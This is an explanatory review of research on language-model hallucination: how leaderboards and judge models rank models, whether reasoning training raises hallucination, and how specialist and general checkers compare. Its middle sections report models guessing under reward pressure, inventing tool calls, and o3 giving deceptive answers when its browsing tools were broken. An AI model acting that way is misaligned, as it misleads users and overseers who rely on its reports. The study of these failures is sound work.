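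The two models keep their order in this example because the detector treats them alike. Another detector might flag free paraphrase more readily than sentences copied from the article, which would favour models that stay close to the original wording. Tamber and colleagues compared Vectara's ranking of ten models with a ranking based on the human labels in FaithBench and found 16 inversions, meaning pairs of models in the wrong order. Ten models make 45 pairs, of which a random ranking would get about 22 wrong, so Vectara's ranking was better than random, but not by a wide margin.

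### Giving the judge human examples

Tamber and colleagues built a replacement called FaithJudge. It gives a language model other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations, along with their notes on what the article really contains. The model then judges the new summary. The tests on FaithBench used nine such examples for each judgment. The best judge was o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model set to high effort. Its balanced accuracy was 84% with the examples, compared with 68.8% at best without them. The number of inversions in the ranking fell from 16 to 6.

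FaithJudge still passed 74 of the 396 summaries in which annotators had found unwanted hallucinations, a miss rate of 19%. It also flagged 27 of the 203 summaries that the annotators considered fully consistent, a false alarm rate of 13%. Another 84 summaries contained additions that the annotators called benign, because they were true although the article did not mention them. FaithJudge flagged 34 of these and passed 50. The date in the London election summary was also true but missing from the article, and FaithJudge does not settle how to treat such additions either.

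A builder can't easily copy this method because it needs human labels for other texts about the same document, and a checker in daily use mostly handles documents without such labels. The 68.8% figure is closer to what o3-mini-high would achieve on hard cases where those labels are missing.

Google's FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard for answers based on long documents, combines the verdicts of three models from different companies, originally GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so that no judge can raise the scores of its own maker's models by favouring their style. Tamber and colleagues tried a similar panel on FaithBench. Adding three weaker models to o3-mini-high and taking a majority vote lowered balanced accuracy from 84% to 80.2%, because the weaker judges could outvote the best one. A panel did help on some of their other data. They also saw little sign that judges favour their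 own responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged 31 of its own responses to be hallucinated, and 29 of o3-mini-high's.

Vectara argues for keeping a small fixed classifier, despite its errors, because a language model used as a judge can change over time. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* describes an attempt to repeat published measurements of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 as hallucination detectors, using the same prompt. Both models' precision and recall came out nearly swapped, and Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in the meantime. Vectara sells a classifier and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the worry is sound. If the judge behind a table changes without notice, a model can rise or fall in the ranking while its own behaviour stays the same.

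### Saying less

Every source-based rate described so far counts unsupported statements and ignores omissions. As Tamber and colleagues point out, a model that copied the article would never hallucinate by this standard. A model that wrote only one sentence, clearly supported by the article, would score almost as well.

Omissions are hard to measure because there is usually no complete list of what a good answer should contain. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, used Formula 1 racing, where public timing data provide such a list by recording every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position. The models had to explain a team's decision using only the data they received. Santillana measured precision, the share of a model's claims that the data support, and coverage, the share of the relevant facts that the model stated correctly. The F1 score (unrelated to Formula 1) combines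 precision P and coverage C as 2PC / (P + C), so a model needs both high precision and high coverage to score well.

In Portuguese, the order by F1 score was almost the reverse of what precision alone would suggest at the two ends of the table.

| Model (Portuguese) | Precision | Coverage | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |
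| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |

Grok was the most precise but came last overall, with about four claims per explanation. Claude made nearly twelve and came first by a wide margin, even though it was the least precise.

Grok's result, which the abstract presents as the main finding, holds only in Portuguese. In English, Grok covered 84% of the relevant facts and had the best F1 score of the six models, and in Spanish it came second. The most precise model was not the best overall in any of the three languages. Santillana found the same with weather forecasts, where DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least precise model in English but had the highest F1 score.

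The exact coverage figures call for caution. When Santillana told the models to state every fact they could support, average coverage in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok's fell from 0.84 to 0.27. The paper takes this as proof that the prompt didn't cause the low coverage, but it is strange for a model to mention fewer facts when told to mention all of them. The paper also acknowledges that in some earlier runs, failures in the scoring software were counted as zero coverage, which briefly reversed a ranking. The main argument doesn't depend on these numbers, because precision by definition doesn't penalize omissions.

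One remedy is to give credit only for work that meets every requirement and contains no material hallucinations. Artificial Analysis now does this in its 120-task version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey.

### Why the rankings disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on one hallucination test and very well on another. On AA-Omniscience in November 2025, it had one of the higher hallucination rates, more than three times Haiku's. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists its rate on the FaithJudge leaderboard as 6.65%, the second lowest of the 12 models listed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was ninth on that list with 16.05%, though newer Claude models soon had the three lowest rates on AA-Omniscience.

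Guessing from memory and misreading a document are separate failings, so a model that guesses about Privy Council cases may still summarise an article accurately. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their classification of models to other kinds of test.

The tests also treat refusals in three different ways. Imagine a model that responds well to 60 of 100 items, makes something up in 10 and declines the other 30:

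- By AA-Omniscience's method, refusals stay in the denominator along with the wrong answers, and the rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.
- By Vectara's method, refusals drop out and the sound responses count, so the rate is 10 out of 70, or 14%. Vectara reports the share of articles that a model did summarise as a separate figure.
- FaithJudge counts an invalid response, such as a failure to summarise the article, as a hallucination. If all 30 refusals fall under that rule, the rate is 40 out of 100.

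The same behaviour produces all three numbers, so cautious models will tend to look best on AA-Omniscience and worst on FaithJudge, even if they never misread a document.

Human judgement doesn't remove the disagreement either. When Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by the annotators' labels alone, the order changed depending on whether they counted only unwanted hallucinations or also benign and questionable ones. The ranking a builder would want depends on whether they mind true additions.

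### Checkers chosen by other checkers

Each of these tables depends on a checker. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the first round of AA-Omniscience, HHEM scores Vectara's summaries, and o3-mini-high is the judge in FaithJudge. A builder who picks a checker from one of these tables is relying on someone else's earlier choice of checker, and inherits that checker's mistakes.

This matters least for AA-Omniscience. Its grader has the reference answer and usually needs only to compare two short strings, such as "24.8" and "28.0". Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini as the grader because it agreed with human graders better than the alternatives did. It matters more for the source-based tables, where the grader does the same job that the builder is choosing a model to do. If the best available model for reading difficult documents writes a correct but subtle summary, a weaker detector may flag it, which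 lowers the better model's ranking.

The tables also rate models on their own writing, but the builder needs a model that can judge other models' writing. Four models appear both on the leaderboard in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* and among the judges that Tamber and colleagues tested on FaithBench, so their writing and judging can be compared directly.

| Model | Hallucination rate as a writer (FaithJudge leaderboard) | Balanced accuracy as a judge (FaithBench, with examples) |
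|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high | 12.52% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.85% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.44% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.74% | 73.2% |

The four models rank in the same order in both columns, as expected if a low hallucination rate carries over from writing to judging. But four models are a small sample, and o3-mini-high was the judge used to measure the rates, including its own. It was also the strongest reasoner of the four, so greater capability could explain both its lower hallucination rate and its better judging.

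## Does training models to reason make them hallucinate more?

In that small comparison, a reasoning model had both the lowest hallucination rate and the best record as a judge. Press reports in early 2025 had spread the opposite view, that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary ones. A builder who accepts that view has a reason to avoid using the strongest models as checkers. The view rests largely on two comparisons, one of DeepSeek's models and one of OpenAI's.

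### Two episodes from early 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported that HHEM flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of those by V3, R1's predecessor without reasoning training. Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025) covered the finding and also mentioned that closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had hallucinated the least.

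Vectara's own post was more cautious than the coverage, and concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning made models less faithful. When pairs of large language models judged the summaries in place of HHEM, R1's hallucination rate was between 3.1% and 4.4% and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. This reduced the gap between them from ten percentage points to little more than one. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a higher rate than GPT-4o when HHEM was the judge (2.4% against 1.5%), but a lower rate with all three pairs of language models.

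The second episode began on April 16, 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card, or safety report, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. A summary of a New York Times article in IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025) described errors as rising after two years of steady improvement and mentioned a 79% rate on one test. That number matches o4-mini's result on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. But o4-mini is a small model, and OpenAI expects small models to hallucinate more because they know less. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) found the change from o1 to o3 interesting but doubted it deserved dozens of headlines, since OpenAI had apparently published no details of PersonQA.

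A more basic problem with using these figures against reasoning training is that o1 is also a reasoning model, so the comparison shows that one reasoning model did worse than another.

The figures also suggest that o3 did worse partly because it answered more questions. On SimpleQA, its right answers (49%) and wrong answers (51%) add up to 100%, so both figures must be shares of all the questions. If the same is true of the PersonQA figures, o1 left 37 in every 100 questions unanswered and o3 left only 8. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and so makes more true claims and more false ones. A larger share of o3's answers were also wrong (36%, against 25% for o1), perhaps because the extra questions it answered were hard ones that o1 had left alone.

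### What happened after o3

OpenAI aimed to reduce hallucinations in its next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking, the successor to o3, made 65% fewer errors per factual claim than o3 on typical ChatGPT prompts with web browsing. The results on FActScore are the most informative because they include models without reasoning training. In this test, models write biographies and a grader checks every claim. With browsing turned off, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives the share of false claims as 24.2% for o3, 5.6% for GPT-4o and 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking. On this test, o3 did much worse than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, but gpt-5-thinking did better than both.

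The grader for FActScore was o3 itself, with web access. OpenAI evidently thought that a model with a high hallucination rate could still check claims if it could look them up.

Later reasoning models have not all followed gpt-5-thinking's example, as GPT-5.5's high rate on AA-Omniscience showed.

### Rewards for guessing

The most widely discussed explanation is that the reward encourages guessing. If a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better however small p is. If a wrong answer instead loses λ points, guessing scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

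*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to language models in general. It says hallucinations begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones at that stage will inevitably produce some false ones. Hallucinations then persist because later training and most benchmarks reward guessing. Vempala, a co-author of the paper, says in a talk of the same title that this later training penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

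The theory isn't specific to reasoning models. Reasoning training may make the problem worse, because it applies such a reward to many problems that all have an answer, but developers can change the reward. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was similar, at 24% and 22%, but a leaderboard that showed only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher.

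### Lost abstention and invented tools

If the reward explanation is right, reasoning training should make a model less willing to abstain. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song et al., 2025) calls this effect a "hallucination tax". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a similar result from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Reasoning training worsened abstention there by 24% on average, but this average covers only two pairs of models.

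Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared six pairs of models, each made up of a reasoning model and a version that its developer had trained only to follow instructions. Half of the questions came from AbstentionBench, and the other half were grade-school mathematics problems, some with one necessary number removed. The instruction-following models did better on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reasoning models did worse on the unanswerable ones. Part of this reversal may arise because the reasoning models are better at answering, which widens the gap between their results on answerable and unanswerable questions even if abstention stays the same.

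The reasoning models often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but then carried on, for example by attempting the solution again. This suggests that they could often see the problem but lacked the habit of stopping.

Ravikumar reports that Yin and colleagues tested models on requests that called for a tool, such as a search engine or calculator, when they had no tool or only an irrelevant one. The right response was to say that no suitable tool was available. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made models invent tool calls more often, even when the training consisted entirely of grade-school mathematics and involved no tools. Ravikumar's explanation is that the models had learned to always produce an answer, and did so even when there was none to give.

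That can't be the whole explanation, because Yin and colleagues saw the same effect when they just used a prompt to switch a model into its reasoning mode. They also found that telling models not to invent tools helped only a little, and that further training against the behaviour made the models less useful. This failure is serious for a checker that must look up citations, because an invented search can make a verdict appear to be supported by evidence that doesn't exist.

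### Helpful additions

R1's high hallucination rate on Vectara's test probably has a different cause, since a model summarising a text rarely needs to abstain. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes R1 as "overhelping", or adding facts that seem relevant. One article said that police had found plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1's summary called it a cannabis grow house. Another gave case numbers for a disease without naming it, and R1 added the name "COVID-19".

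Five annotators then read 50 pairs of summaries, one by R1 and one by V3, chosen because HHEM had flagged only one of the two. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. In 33 of R1's 46, the additions were benign. Excluding summaries with only benign additions, R1 had 13 and V3 had 12. Because of how the pairs were chosen, these counts don't give overall rates, but they suggest that much of the well-known gap between the models consisted of true statements. The benign additions also explain why the gap shrank when language models were the judges, since in the same study, judges given simple prompts passed most of these additions.

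To test whether the reasoning itself caused R1's hallucinations, Vectara also pasted R1's chain of thought into V3's prompt. V3's hallucination rate fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. It fell to 1.5% when Vectara instead asked V3 to think step by step. R1's tendency to embellish apparently came from its training, and adding its written reasoning to V3's prompt did not transfer that tendency to V3.

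That tendency matters to a builder even if the additions are true, because a checker with the same tendency might pass claims that the source doesn't support.

### Training, thinking time and size

The claim that reasoning causes hallucination can mean that training a model to reason causes it, or that having the model think longer about a question does. People also confuse both effects with the effect of model size, since many of the best-known reasoning models are large. Experiments from 2026 help separate the three.

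In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked models about things that don't exist. They made more than 62,000 names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked whether the thing existed, what it meant, or when or where it originated, and counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

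Across these four kinds of question about invented terms, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on R1 hallucinated in about 45% of its responses on average. OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B did so in about 47% at low reasoning effort. Five of the six main models not labeled as reasoning models averaged between 5% and 40%, but the sixth, Google's Gemma 3 12B, had the highest rate of all the models, at 69%. Jung and Gonen did not compare either reasoning model with a version of itself without reasoning training. Their result is therefore consistent with reasoning training increasing hallucination, but differences between developers could also explain it.

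More thinking did not make GPT-OSS-20B hallucinate more. Its average hallucination rate fell to about 29% at medium effort. The true improvement may be smaller, because the figures include only finished answers, and at higher effort the model often ran out of space before finishing.

Hallucination rates depended heavily on how the question was phrased. GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort hallucinated in 2.4% of cases when asked directly whether an invented term existed, the lowest rate of any model in the comparison, but in 41% when asked what the term meant. A checker's task is closer to the direct question, since the checker is asked whether a claim is right, without the prompt presupposing that it is. A model that readily invents details as a generator may therefore be more careful as a checker.

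PhantomBench also compared models of different sizes. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the average hallucination rate on invented events, works and places fell from 27% for the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to 10% for the one with 14 billion, then rose to 27% for the one with 32 billion. The rate was 21% for Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 5% for the earlier Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. But the smaller Llama was also among the models that abstained most often on things that do exist.

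*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of thinking time more directly, because it runs the same model with different reasoning budgets. It uses small simulated worlds in which a program can always determine the correct answer. In the gridworld setting, the model reads descriptions of rooms with objects, doors, rising water and sometimes misleading signs, then answers questions such as which tiles will still be passable several steps later. Questions in the other two settings are about chess positions and the records of an AI agent's work on a computer. A program scores the answers, so no judge model can distort the results.

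In the gridworlds, the reasoning budget had little effect on the overall hallucination rate. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% to 5.0% of its answers at every setting from none to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without thinking to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it. Most of that rise came from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from 19.7% to 27.1% at the highest budget. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to make up plausible intermediate states.

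In HalluWorld's chess tests, thinking cut GPT-5.5's hallucination rate from 48.3% to 0.3% and Sonnet's from 39.7% to 19.8%. These drops are partly due to how HalluWorld defines hallucination, which includes any false statement about the world, even a miscalculated chess move. The models without thinking also had only 256 tokens for an answer, which left them little room to work anything out.

For some questions on the records of agents' work, the right answer was that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. Liu, Gangal and colleagues argue from GPT-5.5's results that reasoning can interfere with abstention. Its accuracy on these questions was 80.8% without reasoning, 77.9% with a low reasoning budget, 76.9% with a medium one and 84.3% with a high one. There were only about 105 such questions, so the drop from none to medium is about four answers and could easily be chance. Sonnet did slightly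 better on these questions with thinking than without.

A third experiment, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models use facts they already know. The paper's TrapQA benchmark includes 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. For example, a description might suit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. The model had to choose between the two names from memory. More thinking reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, and turning reasoning on reduced DeepSeek V3.2's from 37.2% to 10.6%.

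| Test | Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluWorld, gridworlds | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% (none) | 4.8% (high) |
| HalluWorld, gridworlds | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% (none) | 8.1% (maximum) |
| HalluWorld, chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% (none) | 0.3% (medium) |
| HalluWorld, agent records | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% (none) | 13.8% (maximum) |
| TrapQA, scientists | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% (low) | 6.2% (high) |
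| TrapQA, scientists | GPT-5.2 | 11.8% (low) | 10.3% (high) |
| TrapQA, scientists | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% (low) | 3.1% (high) |

Thinking longer seems to help most when the model has the necessary facts and must work something out from them. With low thinking, 61% of Sonnet's errors on TrapQA were on questions where it knew both relevant facts when asked about them separately. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations of model and setting made no errors, so thinking had little left to improve.

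These budget comparisons don't measure the effect of reasoning training, because GPT-5.5 has had the same training whether or not it thinks before answering. The best evidence on training is still Tsvilodub and colleagues' comparison of matched pairs, which concerns abstention in fairly small models.

### Training models to abstain

The same kind of training can also teach a model to abstain. In *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons, writes down whether it trusts its draft conclusion, and then either answers or says that it doesn't know. During training, it makes 16 attempts at each question. If at least one is correct, the abstention part of the reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for "I don't know". If all 16 fail, "I don't know" earns +1. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions it can't solve and to keep trying on those it can sometimes solve. A separate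 reward encourages it to judge its drafts correctly.

Huang and colleagues report that REIN reduced their measure of hallucination by 58% to 72% compared with the base models, while the trained models still answered 86% to 91% of questions on average. The measure counts only wrong answers that the model had judged reliable, so it overstates the drop in wrong answers. For example, on the mathematics benchmark MATH, the ordinary instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B gave about 50 right and 50 wrong answers per 100 questions. With REIN, it gave 51 right and 33 wrong answers and abstained on the rest, which cut errors by about a third with no overall loss of correct answers.

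Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalised reasoning that continued after the model had established whether anything was missing. This improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the chains of reasoning 44% shorter. The training and test questions were different but came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

OpenAI did something similar on a much larger scale. During training, it gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks, such as using a web browser that returned only errors, and rewarded it for admitting failure. When OpenAI tested the model with broken browsing tools, it gave deceptive responses 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. On questions about a missing image, the rate fell from 87% to 9%. On AbstentionBench, the model abstained in only 53% of the cases that called for it, up from 44%.

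By late 2026, some of the strongest models, such as Google's Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, also gave relatively few wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.5 guessed often on that benchmark, but it had the lowest hallucination rate in all three of HalluWorld's settings. In those settings, a model can usually find or work out the answer from what it is shown, as a checker must do with a source text.

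## Do stronger models catch more unsupported claims?

To measure how well a model checks, researchers give it items with known labels and count its misses and false alarms. Liu and colleagues did this with gpt-6-sol, OpenAI's general-purpose text generator, and five decision models, which return only a verdict and a probability. These were Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev, Liquid AI's d1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. All six judged the same 9,852 items from six datasets. Each item tested for one of five kinds of error:

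- A factual contradiction gets a checkable fact wrong.
- A factual fabrication makes something up, such as a "chromoflare device" listed among the great inventions of the 20th century.
- A context inconsistency conflicts with a source or has no support in it. One summary reported four dead attackers where the source reported three.
- A logical inconsistency is a contradiction within the text itself.
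- An instruction inconsistency breaks a rule in the request, such as a ban on spaces.

| Kind of error | Best decision model (balanced accuracy) | gpt-6-sol (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | 78.9% (Decider) | 81.6% |
| Factual fabrication | 82.7% (gpt-6-luna) | 82.0% |
| Context inconsistency | 82.7% (Decider) | 82.7% |
| Logical inconsistency | 73.3% (Decider) | 77.1% |
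| Instruction inconsistency | 71.1% (Decider) | 78.9% |

The general-purpose model leads most clearly, by about 4 and 8 points, where the checker must compare parts of a text with one another or with a list of requirements. The table slightly overstates how well the decision models do, because it shows the best of five, chosen after the results were known. Still, gpt-6-sol cost $30.80 for the whole test, while Decider cost 21 cents.

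### A tie on source checks

Decider and gpt-6-sol tie on checks against a source, but Decider misses far more unsupported answers and gpt-6-sol raises far more false alarms.

The errors Decider misses are mostly isolated or subtle. It caught 96% of the answers with three or more marked errors, almost as many as gpt-6-sol, but only 57% of those with a single error, where gpt-6-sol caught 91%. When all the errors in an answer were subtle, Decider caught 42% and gpt-6-sol 78%. These figures don't account for false alarms, so they favour a checker that flags many answers.

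Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison, and it depends heavily on which model wrote the answer. On answers by Llama 2 models, Decider scored 85% and gpt-6-sol 78%. On answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Decider scored 54%, close to chance, while gpt-6-sol scored 80%. The two tie overall because Decider does somewhat better on the weaker models' answers but much worse on the stronger models' answers. Most current models are stronger than any of these, so the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results are probably the better guide for a builder today. However, GPT-4 makes few errors of this kind, so the 54% may rest on a small number of errors.

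The study has other limits. Liu and colleagues told gpt-6-sol to give a verdict and a probability without an explanation, and they tried only one prompt for each kind of error. The items on context and instruction errors each came from a single dataset, so it is hard to separate the effect of the error type from the effect of the dataset. The dataset can affect such comparisons, since Decider scored 18 points higher on fabrications than on contradictions in one dataset but slightly lower on fabrications in another.

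### Other comparisons of small and large checkers

Two other studies used LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 of the collection's claims to Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested a fact-checking system that they sell, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. They don't name the three models, but they report how each did alone on a sample of 2,992 claims.

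| Study | Checker | Misses | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (source checks) | Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| | gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| Do Rosario and Atef | Jev | 23.2% | 18.2% | 79.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 14.1% | 26.6% | 79.6% |
| Hobbs and Hinson | Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| | Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
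| | Frontier model | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

The false-alarm rates for Jev and Astra are calculated from the published counts. Astra caught 18 more of the 198 unsupported claims, but Jev was right on seven more claims overall, so Jev must have passed 25 more of the 297 supported claims. The balanced accuracies in the table pool all 495 claims. Averaging over the 11 datasets instead, as is usual for this benchmark, gives 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra.

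In all three studies, the general-purpose model missed fewer unsupported claims than the decision models but raised more false alarms, and it scored within two points of them on balanced accuracy. The studies aren't fully independent, because the dataset Liu and colleagues used for their source checks is also part of LLM-AggreFact.

The stronger models caught more unsupported claims, but partly because they flagged more claims overall. Some of that difference depends on the flagging threshold. A decision model normally flags a claim when its estimated probability of an error is above 50%, and lowering that threshold to 30% produces fewer misses and more false alarms. A stricter model also isn't necessarily a stronger one. On source checks, gpt-6-luna missed only 2% of the unsupported answers, fewer than gpt-6-sol did, but it wrongly flagged 70% of the supported ones.

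### Size and the option to abstain

A larger model can also score lower because it abstains more. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave judges 300 real-world claims, each with the relevant evidence mixed with passages about other claims. The judges could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was right on 186 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter version was right on only 156.

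The larger model answered "not enough information" 151 times and the smaller one 93 times. The smaller model's other verdicts were 153 right and 50 wrong, and the larger model's were 118 right and 28 wrong. A team whose staff review every undecided claim might well prefer the larger model, since it would pass on 22 fewer wrong verdicts, but a team without reviewers would probably prefer the smaller one. Pavlíček and colleagues ran both models in compressed form with reasoning switched off, so the result may not hold for the uncompressed models with reasoning on.

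Better evidence can make far more difference than a change of model. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) kept Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker and varied only the evidence for 63 claims from the collection that Pavlíček and colleagues used. Opus was right on 87% of the claims when human annotators chose the evidence, 81% with no evidence, and only 38% with passages from a simple keyword-based search. A builder with a poor search system would gain more by fixing it than by switching to a stronger checker.

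### Small trained checkers

The idea that a small specialist model could match a large general one at this job predates decision models. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic factual errors. They trained small models on these examples to check each fact in a claim and to combine information from several sentences of the document. The best one, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. The paper also introduced LLM-AggreFact, which became a public leaderboard.

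In *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the announcement of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, newer and larger general-purpose models usually scored higher, but first place went to Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a specialist with 7 billion parameters. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives the model's average balanced accuracy as 77.4%. Cost also matters, according to the announcement, because a checker must run on every sentence, so checking a long answer with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as writing it.

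These small models get part of their skill from large ones. The original MiniCheck models learned from data that GPT-4 generated, and Bespoke's model learned from data that Llama 3.1 405B, a model almost 60 times as large, generated. Their success shows that a small model can learn this one task from a strong one, but not that the task needs little skill.

Hobbs and Hinson report that decision models held the top five places on the leaderboard by 15 November 2026, with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, which has 27 billion parameters, ranked first, and a 9-billion-parameter version scored 77.8%. The top score has risen by only about two points since Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B led the leaderboard, although the leading model is almost four times as large. Hobbs and Hinson's own system scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval about two points wide, so most of the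 differences at the top could be due to chance.

Scores may have stalled partly because of the benchmark. On one of its datasets, ExpertQA, all the leading systems score about 60%, which could mean the claims are very hard or the labels are unreliable. The labels are also public, so any of the models may have seen them in training. Averages near 79% are therefore little help in deciding which of two good checkers is better.

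The checkers differ more on long documents. One dataset pairs full-length news articles with multi-sentence summaries, most of them accurate. Decision model A caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it examined each sentence separately instead of judging the whole summary at once. The frontier model's balanced accuracy was 75.0% on a sample from this dataset, while model A's was 67.1% on the full dataset.

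Much smaller checkers show the same weakness more strongly. The laptop classifier that Faujdar and Kadvani tested was close to chance on summaries, but when they combined it with a measure of text similarity, it judged 80% of short answers to questions correctly.

### Cascades

If cheap and expensive checkers make different mistakes, a builder can combine them. In a cascade, one model judges every item and passes the items with its lowest-confidence judgments to another. Liu and colleagues built cascades using only decision models, with the most accurate one first. For source checks, passing a fifth of the items from Decider to Jev raised balanced accuracy to 84.6%, about two points above gpt-6-sol. The cascade cost little more than 1% as much as gpt-6-sol.

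That result is optimistic because Liu and colleagues chose what share of items to pass on using the same items they scored. They then repeated the test, choosing the shares on four fifths of the data and scoring the rest. This time the cascades led gpt-6-sol by 0.1 points on factual contradictions, 2.3 on fabrications and 1.6 on source checks, and all three leads could be due to chance. The cascades still beat the best single decision model on these three kinds of error. They barely helped on logical and instruction errors, where they stayed about 4 and 7 points behind gpt-6-sol, respectively.

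Do Rosario and Atef instead let Jev pass its uncertain claims to Astra. This cascade matched Astra's balanced accuracy for $2.92 per thousand claims instead of $8.93. But passing on the same share of claims at random did just as well, so Jev's confidence was not a useful guide to its mistakes. The cascade also missed 19.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for Astra alone, because Jev still gave most of the verdicts.

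Agreement between two models may be a safer signal than one model's confidence. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepts a claim without sending it to the frontier model if both decision models are confident that the source supports it. This happened for a fifth of the claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right, partly because 78% of all the claims in the test were supported. The frontier model still had to check the other four fifths, so the saving was modest.

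### Checking from memory

Model strength matters more when the checker has no source to read. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered names, numbers or details in accurate Chinese and English passages. One altered passage calls the Israeli music duo Red Axes Norwegian. Fourteen models had to say from memory whether each passage contained an error, or answer "uncertain" for half a point. A model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%.

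Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 84% in Chinese and 85% in English, followed by the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash at 78% and 82%. Most of the others scored between 50% and 70%, including the small Qwen3-8B at 53% and 54%. Even strong models were worse at identifying the altered words than at detecting that something was wrong.

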